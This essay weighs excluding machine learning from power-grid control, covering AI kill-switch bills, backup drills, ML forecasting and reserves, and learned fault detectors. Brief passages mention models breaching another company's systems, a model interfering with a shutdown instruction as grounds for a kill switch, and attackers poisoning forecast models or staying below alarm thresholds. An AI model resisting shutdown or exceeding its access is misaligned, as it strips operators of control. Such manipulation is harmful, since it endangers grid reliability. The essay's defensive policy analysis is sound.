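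The law required a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories and a working group to develop a national engineering strategy, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)*. The Senate committee's version made participation voluntary for energy companies, authorised $11.5 million and gave no agency power to issue new regulations. Congress was concerned about hackers rather than AI, and it funded research into manual and analog backups without requiring any utility to keep one.

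### Applying the argument to AI

In HSToday in November 2025, Mark Bailey, who heads a department covering AI and cyber at the US National Intelligence University, made a similar argument about AI. He warns that a model faced with an unprecedented heat wave or false sensor data might calculate that cutting off a whole region is the best choice and set off cascading failures. But he doesn't want to ban AI, because he thinks the efficiency gains are too large to give up and some modern infrastructure is too complex to run without machine learning. He wants AI to "augment, but not replace, traditional controls", with manual overrides, independent monitoring and clear fallback procedures.

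Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) predicts such a shutdown by 2028. The consultancy sells advice on these risks, so its prediction is weak evidence that the danger is near. In the same publication, Gartner analyst Wam Voster calls for an override that only authorised operators can use. Like Bailey's, this recommendation is for a path that people control rather than for excluding AI.

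Lawmakers have focused on the ability to shut down the models themselves. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached another company's systems. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order these steps after a serious incident. Qualifying incidents include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct nobody intended.

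The company would carry out the order itself, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, so the government would have no switch of its own. The bill covers only systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and only companies that offer them to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. Rep. Ted Lieu has said the current text would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to an article on his office's website. A learned voltage controller would almost certainly be too small to qualify.

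Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that an AI kill switch law would work. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as sufficient, and fears that officials could abuse the power.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January, when any unpassed bill lapses. IT Pro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt in September to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act.

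In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down data centres and AI systems. The campaign group ControlAI backed it. Data centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Members of the House of Lords took up the idea in September, as Kelly reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026).

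The government resisted the Lords amendment from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* quotes this reply but doesn't give the reasoning behind it. If the government meant that too many services now depend on AI, its objection to the switch is also a reason to keep those services able to run without AI.

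In October the government proposed its own amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The bill was back in the Commons by 24 November, when MPs voted on a change to one of the Lords amendments, as recorded in Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). It was still unclear whether the final Act would contain a kill switch.

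Neither the US bill nor the British amendment bans AI from grid controls or relays. But both would make it more important for utilities to be able to run without AI, because a shutdown order could suddenly deprive them of a model they rely on. The US bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether developers should have to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. However, it does not require utilities to have a backup, and an earlier version of the same model might well share the fault that prompted the order.

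### Hacked relays and neglected backups

Conventional digital equipment is vulnerable too. The attackers in Ukraine reached the grid through ordinary industrial control systems, and keeping ML out of a relay would not stop an AI agent outside the grid from attacking it in the same way.

Supporters of exclusion can argue that conventional logic gives attackers fewer openings, because it has no training data to corrupt and a technician can compare its settings with a written record. But these advantages don't help against stolen passwords or infected maintenance software. Geer's essay suggests deliberately disconnecting equipment at the most critical points, which is a better answer. A mechanical overspeed trip on a turbine, or a breaker that a worker can open by hand, works whatever has happened to the network. A conventional relay that shares a network and a maintenance laptop with the ML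 it is supposed to back up may fail along with it. Removing ML is therefore not enough, but there is still a good case for a limited number of isolated or non-digital devices.

A backup that nobody uses may also fail when someone needs it. Suppose a standby controller develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, and each test finds any fault and leads to an immediate repair. The chance that the controller is broken at a random moment is then roughly half the interval between tests divided by ten years. That is about 1 in 240 with monthly tests and 1 in 20 with yearly tests. If nobody tests it for ten years, the chance that it has failed by the end is about 63 percent. To match the safeguards that fail on 1 demand in 100, the utility would have to test it about every ten weeks.

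Staff also lose skills they don't practise. Geer cites the journalist William Langewiesche, who concluded that airline pilots' manual abilities degrade when automation does most of the flying. Langewiesche adds that automation reduces the crew's workload when it is already low and increases it when it is high. A dispatcher who has watched ML run the grid for five years would likewise have to take over when the workload is highest.

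Few organisations seem to have even tested how they would switch AI off. Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals in 2026, and 79 percent said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, IT Pro reports. Kiteworks sells data security software, and its survey covered organisations generally rather than utilities, but the result suggests that a legal duty to have a fallback plan would achieve little without a duty to test it.

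The obvious way to keep a standby path usable is to drill it regularly, as the British amendment would have required of data centres. But drills take up staff time, and switching a live grid from one controller to another carries some risk. These drawbacks are the best reason to prefer a control exclusion to a standby path. If conventional controllers run the grid every day, operators keep their skills and notice most faults quickly, so the utility needs far fewer drills. However, the utility also gives up the benefits of ML control all year. If it instead drilled a standby path by running on conventional controls one day a month, it would give up those benefits on only 12 days a year, but its managers would have to keep paying for the drills even in years when nobody needed the backup.

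## Whether an exclusion would cost operators their forecasts

Only a whole-chain exclusion would take ML forecasts away from grid operators, so the loss of better forecasts is not an argument against keeping ML out of relays, emergency stops or voltage control. The harm from a whole-chain exclusion would depend on how operators use better forecasts. In Great Britain, which has some of the most detailed published results, the main benefit so far is that the operator can hold less backup power, which saves money but doesn't by itself prevent blackouts.

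### From a forecast to a generator's instructions

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs the grid for 45 million people in 15 US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba. MISO's *Load Forecast Uncertainty* (2026) describes how the operator uses its forecasts to schedule and control generation. MISO forecasts load for each hour up to seven days ahead so that it can commit slow-starting power stations, or order them to be running by a certain time. The day before, it runs a market that schedules generators hour by hour, then commits more stations if the schedule may not provide enough power. On the day, its dispatch software uses forecasts in five-minute steps. Automatic control corrects any remaining difference between generation and load every four seconds.

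The most important quantity to forecast is net load, which is demand minus the output of wind and solar farms. If demand is 80,000 megawatts (MW) and wind and solar supply 25,000, other sources have to supply 55,000. Overestimating wind output by 2,000 MW therefore does the same harm as underestimating demand by 2,000 MW. Operators can easily fix an error they discover a day ahead, but if they discover it only a few hours ahead, a station that takes eight hours to start won't be ready in time.

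Operators cover the remaining errors with reserves, meaning generating capacity that can raise its output on request. Better forecasts can reduce the reserves MISO buys to cover forecast errors and similar surprises over periods from a few seconds to three hours, but not the reserve it buys to cover the sudden loss of the largest generating unit.

### When a better forecast saves money and when it prevents blackouts

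Suppose an operator's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1,000 MW and it holds reserves of three standard deviations, or 3,000 MW. If a better forecast cuts the standard deviation to 800 MW, the same rule requires only 2,400 MW. Generators can then sell ordinary power from the other 600 MW of capacity or leave it switched off.

This saves money without making the operator more reliable, because reserves still equal three standard deviations and so run out as often as before. Reliability improves only if the operator keeps more than 2,400 MW in reserve, or if it could not get 3,000 MW before. The table gives the chance that demand exceeds the forecast by more than the reserves can cover, assuming normally distributed errors.

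| Reserves held | Standard deviation 1,000 MW | Standard deviation 800 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 MW | 1 in 44 | 1 in 160 |
| 2,400 MW | 1 in 120 | 1 in 740 |
| 3,000 MW | 1 in 740 | 1 in 11,000 |

An operator that loses its ML forecast can stay just as reliable by buying another 600 MW of reserves, but nobody has 600 MW to sell on a hot evening when every available station is already running. If the operator can get only 2,000 MW of reserves that evening, losing the ML forecast makes a shortfall almost four times as likely. Very large forecast errors are also more common than a normal distribution predicts, so the smallest shortfall probabilities in the table are too low.

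Improving one part of the forecast reduces the total error by less than it reduces the error in that part, because independent errors combine as squares. If the solar forecast error has a standard deviation of 400 MW and the total error has a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, everything else contributes √(1,000² − 400²), or 917 MW. Halving the solar error lowers the total to √(200² + 917²), or 938 MW, a reduction of 6 percent.

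### Solar forecasts in Great Britain

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances Great Britain's grid. It cannot directly see the output of most solar panels, which connect to local networks, so its control room holds reserves in case of unexpected cloud, as NESO's *Innovation in Action* (2026) explains. The non-profit Open Climate Fix built a machine-learning model for NESO that combines satellite images, weather forecasts and live readings from solar panels.

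NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026) reports that the model reduced the mean absolute error from 650 MW to 233 MW for forecasts up to two hours ahead. In this retrospective test, the developers trained the model on data from 2020, tested it on data from 2021, and compared it with the forecast NESO was using at the time. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) claims that the tool is 2.8 times more accurate, which matches this early result. A later version showed a smaller but still large gain, with errors 38 percent lower than those of NESO's forecast.

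Reliability depends more on the largest errors than on the average error. The older forecast was wrong by a gigawatt (1,000 MW) on 23 percent of days, and the new one was on 5 percent. NESO doesn't give the dates of that comparison. The control room received a working version of the new forecasting tool in December 2022, and engineers consulted it daily for more than two years.

NESO found that the new solar forecast reduced the error in its demand forecast by 8 percent. The solar forecast itself improved much more, but solar is only one of several sources of error in the demand forecast, as in the calculation with squares. Some of the gain comes from the satellite images and live readings rather than from ML. The project plan called for a comparison with NESO's existing method using more detailed weather data, which would have helped to separate the effect of the data from that of ML. The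 published results compare the model only with forecasts already in use, so they probably overstate how much accuracy operators would lose under a whole-chain exclusion.

### How much reserve the forecasts save

NESO also commissioned the Smith Institute, a mathematical consultancy, to build an ML model that recommends how much reserve to hold in each half-hour. The model would replace a fixed schedule that changes only when the clocks change, according to the Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator*. In *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, the institute's Kalair (2024) tested several versions on past data, always training on earlier periods and testing on later ones. The target was for reserves to fall short 0.3 percent of the time.

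| Method | Time of decision | Reserves fall short | Average reserve saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Six hours ahead | About 0.6% | – |
| ML | Six hours ahead | 0.6% | 266 MW |
| ML with new solar forecasts | Six hours ahead | 0.8% | 351 MW |
| Fixed schedule | 11 am the day before | About 0.7% | – |
| ML | 11 am the day before | 1.1% | 541 MW |
| ML with new solar forecasts | 11 am the day before | 1.3% | 639 MW |

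The clearest gain in the British work was at six hours ahead, where the basic ML model needed 266 MW less reserve than the fixed schedule and fell short about as often. The day-ahead model saved twice as much but fell short more often, so part of its saving came from accepting more risk. Adding the new solar forecasts and estimates of their uncertainty saved a further 85 to 98 MW but again increased the shortfalls, by about 35 half-hours a year in the day-ahead case.

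NESO values a saving of up to 96 MW from these solar forecasts at up to £30 million a year, but does not mention the added risk. A fair comparison would measure the saving at equal risk. However, the fixed schedule also missed the target, and shortfalls under either method do not necessarily lead to blackouts, because operators have other emergency measures.

A schedule that changes twice a year is easy to improve on, and conventional methods could recover some of the same savings. MISO calculates part of its reserves for each hour and season from the errors of the past two years, using ordinary percentiles. Bin Walid, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied reserves for offshore wind on the US East Coast and found that conventional methods often set reserves too high because they don't account for how errors at different sites are related. Suppose two wind farms have independent errors with a standard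 deviation of 100 MW each, and reserves are set at three standard deviations. Calculating the reserves separately gives 300 + 300 = 600 MW, while calculating them together gives 3 × √(100² + 100²), or 424 MW. A whole-chain exclusion could still allow the combined calculation.

Published results from US operators are more limited. In Texas, ERCOT averages seven ML models to predict how much energy its batteries will hold, in five-minute steps for the next two hours. ERCOT also notes that reserve needs calculated once a year can be too low at times, so more responsive reserves might improve reliability as well as reduce costs. PJM's promising forecast of power exchanges with its neighbours never entered service. Nambiar of the California grid operator lists better forecasts of demand and variable supply as an opportunity in *Artificial Intelligence*, but gives no measured gain.

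### Performance in extreme weather

MISO uses an ML model to predict which days or hours will be unusually uncertain, so that it can hold more reserves then. *Dynamic Reserve*, a 2026 paper by Ghesmati, Tsai and Wang, all MISO staff, reports that live operation of the model has shown improved reliability. A model that is right on most days can still fail on the days that matter, but MISO's *Operationalizing Uncertainty* reports that this one performed well during Winter Storm Enzo, which hit the Gulf Coast in January 2025.

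The results were less encouraging the following autumn. MISO's operations report for the season, an exhibit in Public Interest Organizations' *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay*, gives the model's overall accuracy as 92 percent, but the model correctly predicted none of the six days that turned out to be high-risk. A model that never predicted high risk could have been right on 93 percent of the about 84 days covered. MISO acknowledged that the model needed improvement, according to RTO Insider's *MISO Usage, Outages Up in Fall 2025*.

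MISO needed no emergency reliability actions that autumn, but its independent market monitor found shortages of operating reserves on seven days, including one that lasted 40 minutes (Milton 2026, *IMM Quarterly Report*). Nothing published links those shortages to the model's misses. Six days are too few to show that the model generally fails on difficult days, but they are enough to show that its overall accuracy is a poor guide to reliability.

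Evidence on AI weather models, which learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere, is also mixed. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes two apparently conflicting studies. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that physics-based models predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than AI models did. Olivetti and Messori (2024) found AI models slightly better for the most extreme 5 percent of heat and wind events. Both results may be right, because the training data include many events in the top 5 percent but none as extreme as a new record. Grid operators need good forecasts of both, but the worst emergencies are more likely to involve records.

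*WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports a near-real-time test of Google's latest weather model from 1 July to 11 August 2026. Its wind-speed forecasts at weather stations scored 5 percent better than those of competing AI models on a measure that compares the forecast's whole range of probabilities with what happened. This improvement doesn't settle whether an exclusion would leave operators without the forecasts they need, because the test compared the model only with other AI models and, since it ran during the northern summer, didn't cover northern winter storms.

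A 5 percent better score for wind speed also does not translate directly into a 5 percent better forecast of wind power. The energy in the wind rises with the cube of its speed, so at moderate speeds a 5 percent error in speed can become a 16 percent error in power. Turbines also shut down in very strong winds to prevent damage. Near that limit, a small error in speed can switch a wind farm's forecast between full output and none.

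### Whether a forecast is part of the control path

A forecast has a causal effect on equipment if dispatch software reads it automatically, and someone who wants ML kept out of control might object to it for that reason. When a five-minute forecast of demand rises by 500 MW, generators are instructed to produce more without anyone approving the forecast first. At MISO, a prediction of high uncertainty also raises the reserve requirement above its normal level before the day-ahead market closes.

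An exclusion of AI from control need not cover forecasts. A forecast estimates something the operator can later measure, such as demand at six o'clock, and conventional software then selects a response within limits that engineers set, whereas a controller chooses the action itself. Under this distinction, a utility could not evade the exclusion by training a model to output the "expected" setting of each generator and calling that a forecast. MISO's uncertainty model is closer to being a controller, because its output directly changes what the market buys. But for the products that cover the shortest periods, it can only choose between two levels that MISO calculated in advance from past errors.

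People who want an AI-independent path would do better to ask whether the operator can still dispatch the grid without the ML forecast. If the software accepts a conventional forecast instead, losing ML makes operation more expensive and somewhat riskier, but not impossible. Operators need such a substitute anyway, because forecasting services have outages. NESO reports that its solar service was available more than 99.5 percent of the time, which could still leave it unavailable for nearly two days a year.

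A whole-chain exclusion, which covers forecasts, is hard to apply consistently. ERCOT lists linear regression, which fits a straight line to past data, as a form of ML, so a strict ban would cover simple demand forecasts that could serve as the fallback. The ban would also have to cover weather data produced outside the grid. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since July 2025. The AI model is ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy. An operator could still choose the physics-based forecast today, but it would have to check where every supplier's weather data came from.

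Several safeguards make it unlikely that a bad forecast could cause unlimited harm, though none removes the danger completely. The possibility of such harm would be the strongest reason to accept these difficulties.

### How much harm a bad forecast can do

Reserves absorb the first part of any error. In the illustrative grid, where forecast errors have a standard deviation of 800 MW and operators hold 2,400 MW of reserves, a forecast 1,500 MW too low leaves customers unaffected. New forecasts every few minutes also limit how long an error lasts, and automatic control responds to the grid's actual frequency. Dispatch software keeps the expected flow on each power line within its rating, even when the forecast is wrong. Operators can also compare the ML forecast with a simple statistical one and investigate when the two differ widely.

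Each safeguard has gaps. Reserves are large enough only if future forecast errors resemble past ones, and reserve capacity behind a congested line can't reach the customers who need it. The software applies line limits to planned flows, so if the forecast underestimates demand in one town, the real flow into that town can exceed the limit even when the planned flow did not. Operators can use later forecasts to correct the dispatch, but they can't use a power station that had to be started the day before and wasn't.

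Comparing two forecasts works best for catching obvious errors. Both may rely on the same wrong weather data, in which case they will agree and the comparison will miss the error. In unusual weather, the ML forecast may be right and the statistical one wrong, so an operator who always reverts to the statistical forecast when the two differ would lose the benefit of ML when it is greatest.

An attacker can also stay below the alarm threshold. Walter and colleagues at PJM warn that attackers could corrupt a model's training data, and Nambiar adds that they could feed a model already in use inputs designed to mislead it. Suppose the illustrative operator investigates only when the two forecasts differ by more than 1,500 MW, and an attacker lowers the ML forecast by 1,400 MW on a tight day. Only 1,000 MW of the 2,400 MW of reserves is then left to cover ordinary error. That is 1.25 standard deviations,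 so the chance of running short rises from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 9.

The most avoidable gap arises when an operator uses the same ML model, or the same data, both to forecast net load and to decide how much reserve to hold. If the model misses a coming storm, it may underestimate demand and also produce an unusually low estimate of uncertainty, so the operator holds less reserve when the error is large. The operator can prevent this and keep the ML forecast by setting a minimum reserve from past errors and using the model only to add to it. Doing so would give up some of the savings in Kalair's tests, which came from holding less reserve on days the model rated as low-risk.

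## Whether machine learning detects faults better than conventional protection

All three scopes of exclusion would keep ML out of protective relays and lose whatever it could add there. Many published ML fault detectors have nearly perfect scores, but most of those scores come from simulations. The most detailed recent test doesn't compare ML with a properly set conventional relay. It also leaves out faults that draw little current, such as a broken wire on dry ground, where ML has the most to offer.

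### How conventional relays decide

Most relays on power lines work on one of three principles. An overcurrent relay, like the 600-ampere one that protects the charging site, trips when the current exceeds a set level. It is cheap and needs measurements from only one place, but it works only if a fault draws clearly more current than the heaviest normal load.

A distance relay divides voltage by current to get the impedance between itself and the fault. Impedance increases with the length of line, so a low value means a short circuit nearby. Suppose a 100-kilometre line has an impedance of 0.4 ohms per kilometre, or 40 ohms in total. Engineers commonly set the relay to trip at once for faults on the first 80 percent of the line, which here means below 32 ohms, and to wait before tripping for faults further away so that a closer relay can act first. A solid short circuit 50 kilometres away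 gives 20 ohms, so the relay trips at once.

A differential relay compares the current entering a line with the current leaving it. If 500 amperes enter and 460 leave, 40 amperes are escaping through a fault. This method works even when the fault current is small, but it requires a fast communication link between the two ends. It suits transmission lines better than local distribution lines, where current leaves at every customer's connection, so the currents at the two ends differ even without a fault.

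Resistance in the fault itself can keep the current below an overcurrent relay's setting, as with the broken wire on dry ground. It can also make the fault look further away to a distance relay, especially if most of the fault current comes from the other end of the line. If the fault has resistance R and the line up to it has impedance Z, the relay calculates roughly

Z + R × (total fault current ÷ current from the relay's own end).

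Suppose R is only 3 ohms, but the relay's end of the line supplies a tenth of the fault current. The resistance then appears as 30 ohms. A line's impedance is mostly reactive, so it combines with resistance at a right angle. The short circuit at 20 ohms therefore measures √(20² + 30²), or about 36 ohms. A relay that checks only the size of the impedance would place the fault outside its 32-ohm zone and delay the trip.

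Inverters make such weak contributions more common. A spinning generator can briefly feed a short circuit with several times its normal current, while an inverter's software limits the current to slightly more than normal to protect the electronics. If a solar farm can supply at most 240 amperes, it cannot trip a 600-ampere relay by itself. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection*, add that two-way power flows and varying short-circuit levels often cause relays to operate wrongly or miss faults. A learned detector that uses the whole waveform might catch more of these faults.

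### The error rate that ML has to beat

Conventional protection makes mistakes often enough to leave room for improvement. Reliability bodies call a false, missed or slow trip a misoperation. NERC calculates the misoperation rate by dividing misoperations by total protection operations, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations across the North American high-voltage grid in 2024, a rate of 5.6 percent, down from 6.4 percent in 2020. Misoperations also contributed to 34 of the 60 transmission-related disturbances that NERC analysed for 2024.

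Regional figures suggest that misoperation rates changed little in 2025. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* projected a 2025 rate of nearly 6 percent for a region in the middle of the continent, about the same as in 2024. In the west, the rate was 4.55 percent for 2024, according to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025), and 4.3 percent for the last quarter of 2025.

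Wrong settings were the leading cause of misoperations in 2024, accounting for 26 percent across the continent and 41 percent in the west. Relay failures and malfunctions came second in both cases. If utilities had eliminated every wrong setting, the continental misoperation rate would have fallen from 5.6 to about 4.1 percent. A learned detector could avoid some of these errors because nobody calculates its settings by hand, but engineers still choose its training data and threshold, and they can get either wrong. It would not prevent misoperations caused by a failed power supply or a technician leaving a relay in test mode.

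Better engineering practice may fix many of the same errors without ML. In the south-eastern United States, the regional reliability body SERC set up a task force to classify misoperations by more specific causes and asked its members to compare how they prepare relay settings. Misoperations due to human error fell by 34 percent there in 2024, the largest fall in any region, although NERC considers it too soon to credit the task force.

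A 2021 investigation by Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category of misoperation. Missed and slow trips do more harm, because the fault stays on the grid until more distant relays clear it. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* lists six missed or slow trips in that quarter, more than usual. An ML detector that found every fault but tripped more often in harmless disturbances could make the more common problem worse. NERC's figures cover only the high-voltage grid, so they give no baseline for broken wires on local distribution lines.

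### Three learned detectors on a simulated line

*Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of learned detectors against the criteria used to judge protection systems. It uses 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt line with two parallel circuits. Each simulated episode lasts one second and contains voltages and currents from eight relay locations. Every 2.5 milliseconds, a detector estimates the probability of a fault from the latest 20 milliseconds of measurements, called a window.

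The team compared three ML methods. Gradient-boosted trees, the type of model behind PJM's interchange forecast, used 304 quantities calculated from the waveforms, such as peak current. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, used a weighted sum of the same quantities. A convolutional neural network (CNN) learned patterns directly from the waveforms. As a non-ML reference, the team used a simple measure of how unevenly current divides among the line's three conductors, or phases.

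All three ML methods scored above 0.999 on AUC-ROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen fault window above a randomly chosen fault-free one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. But a relay compares each window with a threshold instead of ranking pairs of windows, and two detectors with almost the same AUC-ROC can perform very differently at the threshold the relay uses.

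Suppose the detector scores 2 percent of fault windows below the top 3 percent of fault-free windows, and ranks every other pair of fault and fault-free windows correctly. It gets 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006 of pairs wrong, so its AUC-ROC is 0.9994. If the utility tolerates false indications in only 0.1 percent of fault-free windows, the threshold has to lie within that top 3 percent, above the low-scoring fault windows. The detector then misses 2 percent of fault windows.

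In the test, the team chose each detector's threshold on separate episodes, allowing false indications in at most 1 of every 1,000 fault-free windows. It then applied the threshold to episodes it had not used to train the detector or choose the threshold.

| Detector | AUC-ROC | Missed windows after the fault has developed | Missed windows at fault onset | Episodes with a false indication after the fault clears |
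|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.99999 | 0.007% | 2.1% | 11.3% |
| CNN | 0.9997 | 0.008% | 10.8% | 12.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.9993 | 1.99% | 29.3% | 16.8% |
| Current-imbalance reference | 0.970 | 38.3% | 99.97% | 19.1% |

Logistic regression missed about 280 times as many developed-fault windows as the trees did, although their AUC-ROC scores differ by only 0.0007. A detector that misses one window can still catch the fault, because it checks another window 2.5 milliseconds later. The trees and the CNN indicated every eligible fault within 40 milliseconds. Logistic regression failed to do so for 0.23 percent of faults, and the reference failed for 25.5 percent.

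The ML detectors were also faster than the reference, with median delays of 1.3 to 1.8 milliseconds compared with 10.2. These times exclude signal filtering, communication, computing and the breaker, so a utility would save at most about 9 milliseconds on a process that can take several tens of milliseconds.

The main weakness of the three ML detectors was false indications after the fault had cleared. These occurred in only 0.12 to 0.16 percent of windows but in 11.3 to 16.8 percent of episodes, because each episode contains many windows. If 200 windows follow the clearing of a fault and each has an independent 0.138 percent chance of a false indication, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99862²⁰⁰, or 24 percent. The measured episode rates are lower partly because neighbouring windows overlap and tend to be wrong together.

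Such an indication could trip the healthy parallel circuit when the grid most depends on it, just after the faulty circuit has disconnected. A practical relay would probably wait for several positive windows in a row. Requiring three would add 5 milliseconds to each trip, which the detectors are fast enough to allow, but the team did not test whether this requirement would remove most of the false indications.

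A stricter threshold also reduces false indications but causes more missed windows. The table gives the share of developed-fault windows missed, followed by the share of episodes with a false indication after clearing.

| Permitted false indications | Gradient-boosted trees | CNN | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 windows | 0.007% / 11.3% | 0.008% / 12.7% | 1.99% / 16.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.195% / 1.6% | 0.039% / 2.1% | 16.1% / 2.2% |
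| 1 in 100,000 | 1.58% / 0.2% | 3.13% / 0.3% | 45.9% / 0.3% |

Which detector is best depends on how many false trips the utility will accept. The CNN did best when the limit was 1 in 10,000, and the trees did best when it was 1 in 100,000. Even at the strictest setting, 2 or 3 of every 1,000 episodes had a false indication.

### What the simulation leaves out

The test doesn't show that ML beats conventional protection, because the reference method it used for comparison is far weaker than the equipment on a real 90-kilovolt line. The reference responds only when the three phases carry unequal currents. A short circuit across all three phases leaves the currents nearly equal, so the reference missed 98.6 percent of those windows, compared with 7.4 percent for faults between one phase and the ground. Oelhaf and colleagues describe the reference as deliberately limited. They also set its threshold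 with the same automatic procedure they used for the ML detectors, whereas an engineer would set a real relay based on a study of the line.

Engineers would normally protect such a line with distance or differential relays. A differential relay might well detect nearly all of these faults, since none has a resistance above 10 ohms. The ML detectors also had perfectly synchronised measurements from all eight locations, whereas an ordinary relay measures only its own end of the line and a differential relay usually has measurements from only two locations.

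A broken wire can cause a fault with a resistance far above the test's 10-ohm limit. If the wire outside the charging site carries 7,200 volts to ground and leaks 40 amperes, the fault's resistance is 7,200 ÷ 40, or 180 ohms. The test doesn't show how the three ML detectors would perform at that resistance, but all three missed the most windows in the quarter of simulated faults with the highest resistance.

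The data also contain no harmless disturbances that could trigger a false detection. Every episode includes a fault, so the team could measure false indications only before the fault began and after it cleared. Starting many air conditioners at once, switching a line or energising a transformer can produce large or distorted currents without any fault. Engineers expect false trips during these events, and detectors that rely on sudden changes and high frequencies might be especially prone to them.

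Before the fault began, the trees gave a false indication in 0.011 percent of the one-second episodes, or about 1 in 9,000. At that rate, a relay running continuously would give about 3,500 false indications a year on a single line. By comparison, relays across the whole North American high-voltage grid misoperated 1,085 times in 2024. A single event in 9,000 is too few to estimate a rate, and ordinary relay logic might reject most such indications. Still, a few thousand one-second episodes cannot show that a detector is safe to leave connected to a breaker for years.

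### Moving a detector to another relay

A supplier would like to train one detector and install it in thousands of relays. In *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026) tested how well a detector works at relays other than the one it was trained on. They simulated a 110-kilovolt power network with eight relays at three substations, trained a small neural network on each relay's measurements, and tested each neural network at all eight relays without adjusting it.

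The average false-positive rate, the share of fault-free windows that the detector labels as faults, rose from 0.088 at the original relay to 0.341 elsewhere. Yet the average F1 score, a common measure of overall performance, barely changed, from 0.730 to 0.734, because the false-negative rate, the share of fault windows that the detectors miss, fell from 0.399 to 0.318.

The F1 score equals 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). About 68 percent of the windows in the study contain a fault, so the average rates give roughly these counts for every 1,000 windows:

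| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original relay | 409 | 271 | 28 | 0.73 |
| At another relay | 464 | 216 | 109 | 0.74 |

The false-positive rate almost quadruples, from 0.088 to 0.341, but the additional faults detected make up for this in the F1 score. The F1 score also doesn't count the fault-free windows that the detector classifies correctly. On a real line, faults occupy perhaps a few seconds a year, so nearly every window is fault-free. A false-positive rate of 0.341 would make the detector useless there, and even 0.088 would be far too high.

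The increase in false positives depended heavily on location. Detectors moved between relays at the same substation had an average false-positive rate of 0.096, close to the original rate. Detectors trained at the middle substation and moved to either of the others averaged 0.670, and the worst single pairing in each run averaged 0.908. The team found that the networks retained some information about which substation their measurements came from, but could not show that this caused the errors.

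These numbers are weak evidence of how well a commercial product would work on an unfamiliar grid. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues deliberately used a simple neural network with no rescaling of its inputs, and they warn against applying the size of the effect to other designs. They also required each relay to detect a fault anywhere on the grid from local measurements alone. Real relays have a different and easier task, which is to trip only for faults in their own zone. The paper cites other work in which a detector that uses the grid's layout handled unfamiliar grids without retraining.

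Copying a detector unchanged from one location to another is also a harsher test than utilities apply to conventional relays, since engineers calculate separate settings for each location. In a fairer comparison, engineers would retrain or recalibrate the detector for each relay. But a line with two faults a year provides only 20 recordings in a decade, so the utility would have to rely on simulations of its own grid. An error in the simulation could then cause false trips, just as a wrong setting does today.

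### How the wider literature tests its claims

Most other research on learned protection offers weaker evidence than these two studies. The scoping review by Oelhaf and colleagues covered 119 studies published mainly between 2020 and 2024. Nearly a quarter reported no performance measure beyond general statements of accuracy, and accuracy can look excellent even if a detector always gives the most common answer. Few tested the effects of noise, missing data or changes in the grid's layout, and most did not consider whether the model could run fast enough on a relay's hardware.

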